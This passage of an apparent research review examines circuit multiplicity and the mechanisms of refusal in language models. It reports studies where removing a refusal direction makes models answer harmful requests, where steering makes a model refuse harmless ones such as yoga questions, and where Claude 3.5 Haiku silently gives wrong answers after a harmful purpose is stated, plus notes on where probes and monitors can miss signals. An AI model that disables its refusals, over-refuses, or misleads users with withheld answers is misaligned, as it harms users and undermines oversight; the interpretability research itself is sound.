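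A shared direction doesn't prove a shared mechanism, as Boguraev and colleagues acknowledge. It shows that the model stores information about singular and plural in the same place for both languages at some point. The steps that put it there could differ, just as different signals lead to head (9,9) in the two name orders. Franco and colleagues traced IOI in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese and found that the model used many of the same components in every language, but some of the signals between them were specific to one language. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language, so the circuit for an English ABBA prompt was more like the one for a French ABBA prompt than the one for an English BABA prompt.

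Lindsey and colleagues found a similar division when Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They took features for the idea of an opposite from an English prompt. When they replaced these with features for a synonym, the model gave a synonym in whichever language the prompt used. Separate features handled the language. The shared part was less uniform than it looks in a diagram. Of 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three graphs.

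Larger models may process different examples more similarly. Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. But Boguraev and colleagues found no overall effect of size on transfer in models with about 1 to 3.4 billion parameters.

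## Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

Different circuits do not necessarily mean different mechanisms. Even a tiny XOR network had 85 perfect circuits, and two studies from 2026, which share an author, show how much circuits can differ in a language model. In one, 75 circuits for a copying task had different edges but did much the same work, which is good evidence that different circuits can describe one mechanism. In the other, two subnetworks with hardly any edges in common each solved indirect object identification (IOI) perfectly. That result shows what parts of a model can do in isolation, which may not be what they do in the intact model.

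### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and must then predict the target. The researchers sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the training text and added a control condition that mixed the bands in natural proportions. They then ran Conmy and colleagues' search three times per condition, with fresh words each time, in five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This produced 75 circuits (5 conditions × 5 models × 3 runs).

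The circuits initially appeared specialized. In every model, circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands. In the four larger models, rarer words produced larger circuits. In the largest model, only 15% of the edges appeared in all five conditions. Its circuits found on low-frequency words scored 92.1% on high-frequency words, but those found on high-frequency words scored only 71.7% on low-frequency words.

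Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that it would be a mistake to conclude from this evidence alone that the model uses one mechanism for rare words and another for common ones. They use the term *phantom specialization* for a difference in structure without a matching difference in function.

Much of the structural difference between circuits is noise from the search. The extra Jaccard overlap within a band was only 0.013 to 0.032, about as much as repeated runs varied. In the largest model, 21–27% of edges appeared in all three circuits from one band, yet each circuit did about as well on the other word samples as on its own.

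The circuits also have a common core, although its size depends on how the core is defined. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' accuracy. The edges found in all five recovered much less, from 71% in the smallest model to 14% in the largest. Edges shared by every circuit can fail to recover the accuracy even when each circuit is faithful, because two runs of a search could return circuits with no edges in common, as in the example of the two-cue phishing emails.

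Another test added each condition's remaining edges to the strict core. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on the condition the edges came from and by 0.733 on the others, while random edges added 0.010. The test probably added every edge outside the core, not just those specific to one condition as the paper describes, because in all five models the gain on the edges' own condition matches the whole gap between the strict core and the full circuit. The added edges would then include some shared by three or four conditions, which should transfer anyway. The edges unique to one condition had 0% accuracy on their own, and only 1–2% of them appeared in all three runs, which is better evidence that they are noise.

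The researchers also recorded the residual stream at the last word of one prompt and inserted it into a run on a prompt from another band. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted state at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the bands matched. But these figures come from the layers where this swap worked best, such as layer 11 of 12 in Pythia-160M and layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M. By that point the model may already have found the word it will output. If so, the swap shows that the model stores the answer in the same format for rare and common words, but not that it found the answer in the same way.

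The one real effect of frequency was that the model's leading guess settled on the final answer later for low-frequency words (78–90% of the way through the layers) than for high-frequency words (61–72%). A monitor that reads a layer three quarters of the way through could find the answer for common words and miss it for rare ones, even if both use the same mechanism.

The study's biggest weakness is that it has no positive control, a case with two known mechanisms that the tests should tell apart. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried a reversed copying task, but accuracy was 0%. A version without the ten distractor words seemed to use the same mechanism as the original. So we don't know whether these tests would have detected a real difference. The researchers also cite a 2025 study by Matéo Mahaut and Francesca Franzon, which found that similar-looking repetition can come from different internal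 processes. Phantom specialization also doesn't explain the few pairs of task variants, out of Rai and colleagues' 136, whose circuits failed on each other's prompts.

### Keeping a component or keeping its connections

Whether researchers notice phantom specialization depends on how they test a circuit. An *edge-level* evaluation keeps only the connections that the search selected. A *source-level* evaluation keeps all outgoing connections of any component with at least one connection in the circuit. If a head sends its output to 100 later components and the search selected two of those connections, the edge-level test keeps only those two, while the source-level test keeps all 100.

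Source-level evaluation raised the strict core's accuracy by 0.22 in the smallest Pythia model and by 0.85 in the largest. A researcher who used it would conclude that the core is nearly sufficient and miss that each circuit completes the core with different edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore recommend edge-level scores for comparing circuits.

Source-level scores are still useful for testing whether these components are enough if they can communicate freely. That may even be the better test for monitors, because a probe on the residual stream reads what components write, regardless of which later components use it. A difference in edges alone may therefore not affect the probe.

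### Two subnetworks with 4% overlap

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) challenges the assumption that each ability of a language model sits in one more or less unique place. The team, which is different from the Chen and colleagues cited earlier, looked for circuits that differ from one another as much as possible.

Their main search leaves the model's weights alone and learns a score ℓ for every edge. The function σ turns this score into a number between 0 and 1, roughly the probability that the edge stays. The search adjusts the scores to minimize a sum of four penalties:

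L = L(task) + λ₁ L(size) + λ₂ L(completeness) + λ₃ L(overlap)

The first penalty is for wrong answers and the second for keeping many edges. The third applies if the rest of the model can still do the task without the subnetwork. The fourth, the *overlap penalty*, is the new part. If R is the set of edges in a subnetwork found earlier and |E| is the number of edges in the model, then

L(overlap) = (1/|E|) × the sum of σ(ℓ) over all edges in R

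The search now penalizes reusing edges from the earlier subnetwork, so it favors other edges. When the researchers test a subnetwork, they set the values carried by every edge outside it to zero.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, this produced subnetwork A with 1,158 edges and subnetwork B with 1,289. Both chose the right name every time. They shared 96 of 2,351 distinct edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, but two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46 edges. The subnetworks overlap more in their components (64.2%), but each contains about 70% of all components, so random selection would give an overlap of 54%.

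The penalty accounts for much of the difference. Two searches without it, started from different random seeds, found subnetworks that overlapped by 18.5%. Across eight other tasks, mostly on grammar, the overlap was 5–11% with the penalty and 20–26% without it.

The researchers then ran the penalized search 20 times on IOI. The subnetworks averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Together they used 7,382 edges, of which only 11 appeared in all 20. Chen and colleagues take the shrinking intersection as evidence that the searches are not converging on a common core. But the 11 edges look very much like a common core. With those edges alone, the model still chose the right name more than 90% of the time, and if each run had picked 3% of the edges at random, the chance that even one would appear in all 20 would be practically zero.

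An exhaustive search within those 11 edges found three that reached 86.7% by themselves. They form a chain from the input to the first-layer MLP, then to attention head (10,7) and the output. Removing them from the larger subnetworks reduced average accuracy to 52.3%, close to chance. When the researchers banned them from the search, it no longer found any subnetwork above 80%.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that no edge is indispensable. In the full model, removing any one of the three left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two lowered it to about 31%. This difference is hard to explain, because the edges form a single chain, and removing one should disable it as thoroughly as removing two. Their other argument is that searches without the three edges succeed if the prompts all have the same name order. But this makes the task much easier, because the answer is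 always in the same position and a subnetwork can get every prompt right without identifying who gave something to whom.

### What the model does and what its parts could do

The three-edge subnetwork is small enough to compare with what is known about the intact model. It includes head (10,7), which Wang and colleagues had already studied in their work on IOI. In the intact model, this is one of the heads that push against the right name, lowering the score of the name that the name movers are copying. Yet as part of the three-edge subnetwork, it usually produces the right answer.

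The likely reason is that most of the head's inputs are missing. Some of a head's inputs determine where it attends and others determine what it passes on, and the three-edge subnetwork keeps only an input of the second kind. The head can't pick out a name, so it should spread its attention evenly over the sentence and lower the score of every word in it, more so for words that appear more often. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so "Mary" ends up with the higher score. This rule works for IOI, but GPT-2 small doesn't normally solve the task this way.

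The larger subnetworks keep more of the model's normal computation, and nobody has worked out what each of them computes. But there are signs that they too show what the model could do rather than what it does. When Chen and colleagues removed subnetwork A from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, slightly below chance, although 1,193 of subnetwork B's 1,289 edges were still there. If the two were independent mechanisms running side by side, subnetwork B should have kept working, just as unit B in the phishing network still flags a two-cue email after unit A is removed. Either subnetwork B depends on the 96 edges it shares with A, or it works only when the rest of the model is turned off.

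The number of alternatives also depends on how much of the model's behavior a circuit has to reproduce, and on what replaces the edges outside it. Chen and colleagues repeated two other searches for IOI circuits, changing only the random seed or the order in which the search visited attention heads:

| Search | Condition | Edges in all runs | Average circuit size | Share in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
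| Edge Pruning | must choose the right name | 35 | 320 | 11% |
| Edge Pruning | must match all of the model's output probabilities | 226 | 499 | 45% |
| Conmy and colleagues' search | removed edges carry zeros | 302 | 2,195 | 14% |
| Conmy and colleagues' search | removed edges carry values from other prompts | 174 | 353 | 49% |

The circuits were much more similar when they had to match the whole output, or when the removed edges carried realistic values. Chen and colleagues argue that matching the whole output only makes the search look stable, because it forces the circuit to keep edges unrelated to IOI. That may partly explain the similarity, but a circuit that has to match the model closely is also better evidence of what the model does than one that only has to favor the right name out of two.

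Chen and colleagues still show that GPT-2 small contains many small subnetworks that can do IOI, so nobody should present the output of a single circuit search as the mechanism. But this doesn't show that GPT-2 small uses many mechanisms when it processes an IOI sentence.

The same caution applies to the XOR networks of Méloux and colleagues, who also ran each circuit as a standalone network. When they widened the two hidden layers from two neurons each to five, the median number of valid circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Language models are far larger than these networks but also learn far more tasks, so we can't tell from these results which effect is stronger in a language model.

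### Why there could be so many circuits

Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. Their four-step argument rests on *superposition*, which here means that many components write into the same space and their contributions add up. Different sets of contributions can then produce nearly the same total, as 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 both make 8.

1. Assume that each edge makes a fixed contribution to the model's output scores, so that a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions.
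2. Count the circuits. If a model has E edges, there are "E choose s" circuits with s edges, which is usually an enormous number.
3. Divide the possible outputs into boxes of width δ. If no edge changes any score by more than B, and there are D scores to match across all test prompts, there are at most (2sB/δ + 1)ᴰ boxes, after rounding up the fraction.
4. If there are more circuits than boxes, at least two circuits must be in the same box, so their scores differ by at most δ. If a box contains enough circuits, two of them must also have few edges in common.

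The counting shows only that the two circuits agree with each other, and they could both be wrong. They give the same answers as the full model if we also assume that both circuits' scores are close enough to the full model's. The first step is doubtful too, because a linear approximation works best for small changes and these subnetworks leave out about 97% of the edges.

The counting condition is also hard to meet. The proof treats each attention head and each MLP as one edge, which gives GPT-2 small 156 edges and at most 2¹⁵⁶, or about 10⁴⁷, circuits. If we look at only one score per prompt and distinguish only ten levels of it, 50 prompts give 10⁵⁰ possible combinations of scores. That is more than the number of circuits, so the argument no longer guarantees that two circuits will match. Dividing the model into more edges allows more prompts, but there is still a limit. The theory makes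 it plausible that a large model has many circuits for a narrow task, but it doesn't establish this for IOI.

### Backup heads and the hydra effect

Researchers knew before 2026 that language models can compensate for missing parts. The backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small take over much of the copying when researchers remove the name movers. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found similar behavior in whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family.

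The researchers asked the model to complete facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The *direct effect* is how much the layer's output adds to the answer's score when translated straight into scores for words. The *total effect* is how much the answer's final score changes when they replace the layer's output with its output on a different prompt. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because replacing a layer's output also deprives later layers of that output.

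Later layers compensated for the loss. In one example, when the researchers ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, so the compensation did not come from training with missing parts.

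Only one of the two kinds of compensation looks like a backup mechanism. Suppose a layer adds 2.0 to the score of the right answer, but ablating it lowers the final score by only 0.6. A later attention layer might add back 0.9 of the remaining 1.4, which looks like a backup. The other 0.5 might come from an MLP that normally lowers the right answer's score and now lowers it by less.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that this kind of counterweight is common in ordinary operation. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, a layer often partly reverses what the previous layer wrote. The cosine similarity between neighboring layers' contributions averaged about −0.2, where 0 would mean they are unrelated. The correction also grows and shrinks with the contribution it corrects. When a researcher ablates a layer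 in such a model, the next layer has less to reverse, so the damage looks smaller even if no backup takes over. GPT-2 does not show this pattern, so it can't explain the backup heads there. The pattern matters for monitors because a probe placed directly after one layer may read something the next layer is about to remove.

Chen and colleagues argue that their subnetworks differ from backup heads because a backup head does little until something else breaks, while the subnetworks are already present and active during normal operation. They are right about backup heads, but their experiments don't establish the claim about the subnetworks. Each subnetwork did the task while about 96% of the model's edges carried zeros, which is a much bigger disturbance than the loss of a few heads. Nearly every edge carries some signal in normal operation, so the subnetworks are active in a weak sense. To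 show that A and B both help produce the answer, researchers would have to compare the signals on their edges in the intact model with those in the isolated subnetworks, or remove A alone, B alone, and both together from the intact model and compare the damage.

### Tests that could separate two mechanisms from two descriptions

The most direct test for parallel mechanisms is to remove two candidates separately and together, as with units A and B in the phishing network. Bayat Makou and colleagues say that only such an experiment could show that a model has several independent routes for copying, and they did not run one. Self-repair can confuse the result, since a dormant backup also limits the damage from the first removal. The test should therefore include a measurement of what each candidate contributes before anything is removed.

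When a model may use different mechanisms on different inputs, the natural test is whether the circuit found on each set of inputs also works on the other set. If neither does, that is good evidence of different mechanisms, provided that circuits from repeated runs on the *same* prompts do transfer to each other. If both do, their difference in edges doesn't matter for the task, but there may still be more than one mechanism, because each circuit could contain two, like the mixed circuit for addition and entity binding.

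Repeated extraction provides the baseline for a transfer test. It shows how much circuits differ when the task stays the same, and which edges recur. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three runs, keeping the edges that appear in most of them. But runs that use the same search method can all miss the same parts of the circuit. For example, a method that relies on noising can miss the same parallel route every time. Changing the search method as well as the random seed gives a stronger check.

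Swapping internal states between two conditions can show that a model represents an intermediate result the same way in both. The test is most informative in the middle of a computation, before the model has computed the answer. But even a perfect score doesn't identify the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms on their XOR network by swapping the states that should correspond to each algorithm's intermediate steps. Both algorithms got perfect scores, and there were 159 ways to match their steps to the network's neurons.

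Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way around having to identify the algorithm at all. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can check every network, so they estimate the answer from samples:

1. Take two models and a circuit for the task in each.
2. Make a variant of the first model by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave its mechanism intact.
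3. Check whether the first model's activations are more similar to its variant's than to the second model's. Similarity here means how well a linear transformation turns one set of activations into the other.
4. Do the same starting from the second model, and repeat the whole procedure n times.

Each of the n rounds has two comparisons. If s is the number of comparisons in which a model was closer to its own variant, the score is 1 − |s/n − 1|. If the models share a mechanism, this should happen in about half of the comparisons, so s/n and the score are both about 1. If it happens in every comparison, s/n is 2 and the score is 0.

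This test does have a positive control. Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count duplicates. They built 100 networks for each algorithm. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high, while pairs that matched a sorting algorithm with a counting one averaged 0.01. Scores among the four sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, so the test also detected that these algorithms are related. On IOI, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families, although a few pairs from different families scored higher than expected.

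The method mostly compares different models, but a monitor's designer wants to compare different inputs to one model. Sun and Toneva come closest by comparing how GPT-2 predicts the next word with how it identifies parts of speech. The score was 0.48 across all words and higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, but there is no known right answer to check these scores against. The method also requires a circuit to begin with, and there may be many to choose from.

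In Sun and Toneva's theory, as in the phishing network, whether different circuits count as different mechanisms depends on the level of detail. If an interpretation specifies the whole circuit, which is the finest level, networks are equivalent only when their computations are identical. At the coarsest level, an interpretation describes only which outputs go with which inputs, so all networks with the same behavior are equivalent. The useful level for a monitor is the one at which it reads the model, and two mechanisms count as different if a detector fitted to the activations from one misses the other.

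## Does refusal run through one mechanism?

Refusal seems to depend only partly on one mechanism. Very different requests, such as one for help with a crime and one about a person who doesn't exist, activate a shared signal before the model answers. But they activate it in different ways, and some refusals continue when researchers remove it. Evidence from 2024 suggested that a single direction was behind refusal in general, but later studies looked at more kinds of refusal and found more structure.

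### The single refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on harmful and harmless instructions, recorded the residual stream after the instruction, and averaged the activations within each group. The *refusal direction* is the difference between the two averages:

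r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

If activations had only two numbers, and the two groups averaged (5, 1) and (1, 1), the difference would be (4, 0), and only the first number would separate the groups. The researchers computed such differences at many places in each model and kept the one with the strongest influence on refusal.

They then tested whether the direction causes refusal. Removing it led the models to answer many harmful requests they would normally refuse, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction barely changed most scores on tests of general ability, so the removal had not simply damaged the models.

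These tests show that the direction is a cause of refusal, not just a correlate, but they don't show what it represents. Arditi and colleagues called their result an existence proof and noted that the direction might stand for "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

An average can also combine several mechanisms, as it does in a circuit search. Suppose half of the harmful prompts shift the activations by one unit along a direction a, and the other half shift them by one unit along a perpendicular direction b. Suppose also that each kind of refusal needs an activation of at least 0.6 along its own direction. The average shift is (a + b)/2, which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both a and b. Adding enough of it raises the activation along both directions above 0.6. Removing its direction cuts the first group's activation along a, and the second group's along b, from 1 to 0.5, so both kinds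 of refusal disappear. A single direction would then control two kinds of refusal that use different directions.

### Cones and independent directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by training them instead of averaging activations. Adding more of a direction had to make refusal more likely, and removing it had to stop the model from refusing harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

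The researchers then looked for whole regions of such directions. They trained a set of perpendicular directions b₁ to b_N so that every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero,

would also control refusal. These combinations form a *refusal cone*. In the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, the researchers found cones of up to five dimensions. The directions in a cone were not equally good. As the number of dimensions grew, the weakest of them had less and less effect, especially in small models. Larger models may simply have more room, since the residual stream has 5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 1,536 in the one with 1.5 billion.

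Perpendicular directions can still affect each other. If a researcher removes one of them in an early layer, the nonlinear layers that follow may write less of the other. Wollschläger and colleagues saw this happen between the difference-of-means direction and a trained direction perpendicular to it. They therefore introduced a stricter criterion, *representational independence*. Two directions λ and μ meet it if removing either one leaves the other equally strong in the activations x at every layer:

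cos(x, μ) = cos(x after removing λ, μ), and the same with λ and μ exchanged.

Wollschläger and colleagues added a penalty for violating this condition and found several directions that nearly satisfied the condition and still controlled refusal, although each further direction was weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several of them together had a larger effect than removing one. Combining difference-of-means directions from several layers did not increase the effect. They conclude that several independent mechanisms produce refusal.

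But directions can be independent in this sense and still contribute to a single decision. Suppose a model refuses when A + B is greater than 5, where A and B are its activations along two perpendicular directions. A harmful request sets both to 4, so the model refuses. Removing either direction leaves a total of 4, which stops the refusal. A harmless request sets both to 0, and adding 6 along either direction causes a refusal. The directions are independent because removing one doesn't change the activation along the other, but refusal depends on a single test of their sum.

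The training method is another reason for caution. Wollschläger and colleagues trained all the directions to produce the same target answers, which they had generated with the difference-of-means direction. They acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. Like the search for dissimilar IOI subnetworks, their method finds what *can* control the output. They showed that text in the prompt can weaken one of the independent directions, but they did not show that ordinary refusals depend on it.

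### Harmfulness and refusal

A model could represent a request as harmful without refusing it, or refuse a request that it represents as harmless. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for this difference at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last of the fixed tokens that the chat format adds after it.

They first located two clusters of activations, one for harmful instructions that the model refused and one for harmless instructions that it accepted. Then they checked which cluster was closer when the model behaved wrongly. At the end of the instruction, activations for harmful instructions that the model accepted were closer to the harmful cluster, and those for harmless instructions that it refused were closer to the harmless one. At the end of the whole prompt, the pattern reversed, and activations grouped by whether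 the model was about to refuse or accept.

Zhao and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. Adding either one made models refuse harmless instructions, so counting refusals couldn't distinguish them. They therefore appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm and required the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless instruction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

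The first result is strong evidence for a separate representation of harmfulness, because the added direction made the model give an agreeable answer instead of a refusal. The second result is weaker evidence, because "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal. A push toward refusal would make that answer more likely whether or not the model's assessment of harm had changed.

Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions varied across risk categories, while refusal directions were more consistent. This suggests that different kinds of harm lead to a common refusal signal. *HARC* (2026) builds on the separation between harmfulness and refusal with a fine-tuning method that couples the two directions to make models safer.

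### Eleven sets of requests

Most of this work used harmful requests, but models also decline requests for other reasons. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, February 2026) compared 11 sets of prompts that call for refusal. Six sets concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, crime and professional advice. Two ask for things the model can't do or assume it has a body and a personal history. Two contain requests that are incomplete or have no determinate answer, and one comes from a benchmark for excessive caution. For each set, the researchers computed a difference of means from 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 that don't.

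In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6 and ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. Sampling noise can't explain these differences, because directions from fresh samples of the same kind of request had average similarities of 0.96 to 0.99. The directions formed two clusters, one for safety and content policy and the other for impossible or unclear requests.

The table compares eight of the sets. The second column shows how similar each set's direction is to one from a broad set of safety prompts. The third gives the reason Gemma most often gave for refusing when the researchers added that set's direction. The last shows how often the models still refused after the researchers removed a single direction derived from safety prompts.

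| Type of request | Similarity to broad safety direction | Main reason given after steering | Still refused: Gemma / Llama / Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the model as human | 0.23 | inability (100%) | 45% / 40% / 47% |
| Incomplete | 0.13 | unclear request (76%) | 34% / 11% / 15% |
| No determinate answer | 0.31 | inability (92%) | 45% / 49% / 28% |
| Unsupported task | 0.30 | inability (100%) | 45% / 38% / 28% |
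| Mixed safety concerns | 0.66 | safety (56%) | 15% / 43% / 17% |
| Hate speech | 0.70 | safety (72%) | 0% / 2% / 11% |
| Crime | 0.73 | safety (88%) | 0% / 11% / 4% |
| Professional advice | 0.51 | safety (100%) | 6% / 4% / 2% |

The directions differ in geometry, but steering along any of them had nearly the same effect on how often a model refused. At high strength, all 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of both harmful and harmless prompts. Joad and colleagues describe this as a single shared control knob. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused. When Gemma was asked how to steal from an old lady, its refusal mentioned its lack of a body after steering along one direction and the wrongness of theft after steering along another.

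Part of the agreement is a ceiling effect, because the directions can't differ much once a model refuses almost everything. At moderate strength, the four directions for impossible or unclear requests made Gemma refuse 38–40% of harmless prompts, compared with 56–82% for the other seven, while all eleven made it refuse more than 90% of harmful ones. There were also exceptions at high strength, such as the direction for incomplete requests, which made Qwen refuse only about half of the prompts.

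The topics of the prompts don't fully explain the difference in style. Joad and colleagues rewrote safety prompts to keep their subject but ask for something the model couldn't do. Steering with a direction from the rewritten prompts raised the number of refusals that cited inability from 6 to 26 out of 50. Rewriting safety prompts to be unclear had no such effect, perhaps because an obviously harmful request draws a safety refusal however vague it is.

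### What remains after removing the safety direction

Joad and colleagues report that refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 remain on the non-safety sets, and they take this as a sign that refusing those requests relies on additional components. The individual values range from 0.11 to 0.49, so more than half of the non-safety refusals stopped, even though the direction came from safety prompts. The experiment is therefore evidence for a shared component as well as for separate ones.

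The averages make the boundary between the two look cleaner than it is. Llama still refused 43% of the mixed safety requests, about the same share as in the non-safety sets. The figures for Llama and Qwen are also harder to interpret, because the researchers chose prompts that Gemma refused and didn't compare each model with its own earlier behavior.

Some non-safety refusals may also remain for the simpler reason that the model lacks what it needs to do the task. Even with a refusal mechanism removed, a model asked to transcribe a recording it never received can only invent a transcript or say that it has no recording, and the second answer counts as a refusal.

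In another test, directions from single sets stopped few refusals in Gemma, even on requests similar to those used to find them, so their failure on other requests is poor evidence of separate mechanisms. Directions from a mixture of all 11 sets stopped more refusals on average, 35–46% depending on the model, but the results varied widely with the sample. Joad and colleagues see this broader effect as a sign of a common core. It could also come from averaging, since (a + b)/2 in the earlier example affected both kinds of refusal even though each used a different direction.

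Joad and colleagues also ranked sparse autoencoder features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. Many features ranked highly for every set, while others ranked highly for only one or a few, such as features for harassment, exact predictions of the future or audio transcription. The researchers call these a shared core and a tail of specialized features.

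Any two sets shared 73–98% of their top 1,000 features. This probably overstates how much the sets have in common. Only a few features are active on any one token, so many of the 1,000 must hardly distinguish refused prompts from answered ones. The features' labels are also uncertain. Given examples from all the sets, a language model labeled one shared feature as harmful public communication. Given only requests beyond the studied model's abilities, it labeled the same feature as a request for an unsupported medium. All these features come from the position just before the answer, where different refusals probably look most alike. Joad and colleagues point out that features that respond to a request's content may appear earlier.

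### A fictional person and a real one

In Joad and colleagues' comparison, the sets differed in wording as well as in the reason for refusal. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) matched the wording much more closely. A model should refuse a question about a fictional person's phone number because it lacks the information, and the same question about a real private person to protect that person's privacy. Each question was paired with a nearly identical one that the model could answer. The final dataset had 213 of these groups of four, and six models responded as intended to all of them.

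The two refusal directions were more alike than most of those in the earlier comparison. Their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where it was highest. This may be because the prompts were more closely matched, so fewer accidental differences between them affected the averages.

Son and colleagues also split each direction into a part along the common direction, which lies midway between the two, and a remainder. The common part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95 and the remainder 0.32 to 0.39. These lengths provide no information beyond the cosine similarity. If two directions of length 1 have cosine similarity c, the common part always has length √((1 + c)/2), which is about 0.71 even when the directions are perpendicular.

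The transfer test is more informative. Probes trained on safety refusals classified 80–86% of the knowledge cases correctly, but probes trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58–63% of the safety cases correctly, where chance is 50%. One of several possible explanations is that the knowledge probes learned to detect unfamiliar names, which would work very well on the knowledge cases and be nearly useless on the safety cases. The two kinds of refusal would then have different triggers but could still share everything after the trigger.

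Son and colleagues propose that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies why. The refusal directions were most similar a quarter to halfway through the layers, and a component specific to knowledge refusals became prominent only in the last layers. When the researchers translated the final directions into words, the shared direction favored "sorry" and "regret". The difference between the two refusal directions separated words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy".

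The two kinds of refusal diverge again after the point where they are most alike, which complicates the idea that different causes meet in one late control. But the late difference may concern only the explanation the model is about to write. The order of events is also less clear than "commit, then specify" suggests, because the gap in transfer between the probes already appeared in the early layers. Some information about the reason for refusing therefore precedes the supposed commitment.

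*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) shows that the measured effect of an intervention can depend heavily on what counts as refusal. It separates formal refusals, in which the model says "I cannot", from deflections, in which it changes the subject or the framing. In one test on Gemma-2-9B, removing a component tied to a category of requests reduced formal refusals from 65% to 40% of outputs and raised deflections from 35% to 50%. The remaining 10% of outputs after the removal were neither. A researcher who counted both as refusal would see a drop from 100% to 90% and miss the shift from formal refusals to deflections.

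The same paper gives evidence of a progression from content to refusal across layers. The features most closely tied to one of the components concerned step-by-step guides and chemical reactions in an early layer, and apologies and safety warnings in a late layer.

### Withheld multiple-choice answers

A refusal mechanism can also produce behavior that doesn't look like refusal. In preliminary results published in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 two-choice questions. The model answered all of them correctly. When the user first stated a harmful purpose, accuracy fell to 48.1%, and the model gave wrong answers without saying that it was withholding anything.

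The harmful purpose might change which answer the model represents as true, but a feature for "correct answer" was still more active on the right option in about 93% of cases. A late component might flip a correct choice, but the attention heads that normally fetch the correct option had already stopped favoring it. The remaining explanation is that something stops the model from retrieving the correct answer.

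The third explanation fitted best. One feature stood out at the position where the model chooses its answer. Goel and colleagues called it "refuse and redirect" because in other text it was active when the model detected harm and offered a safer alternative. Together with harm-detection features on the answer options, it lowered the heads' attention. When they suppressed this one feature, accuracy returned to 93%.

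An accuracy of 48.1% is about what guessing between two options would give, so the model may be losing access to the right answer on many questions instead of picking the wrong one on purpose. Its answers still mislead the user. One mechanism here contributes to two behaviors that people would label differently, which is the converse of mechanistic heterogeneity.

Harm detection was harder to control than refusal. Suppressing the harm-detection feature on the correct answer didn't reliably restore accuracy, but strengthening it on the wrong answer raised accuracy to 81%. Goel and colleagues suggest that the model may collect evidence of harm across many layers before it reaches the refusal feature, in which case many causes would lead to one control. They found signs of similar interactions when users described medical symptoms or asked for a fake invoice, but left open how far the mechanism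 extends.

### Other languages and access to tools

Research across languages also suggests that refusal relies on a shared signal, but that the inputs to that signal vary more. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found that refusal directions transfer between languages, although models often separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) report in *Minionese* that in languages with less training data, harmfulness can often still be read from the activations, but the signal along the refusal direction is too weak to trigger a refusal. They computed that direction from English prompts, so a refusal signal specific to another language would also look weak on this measure.

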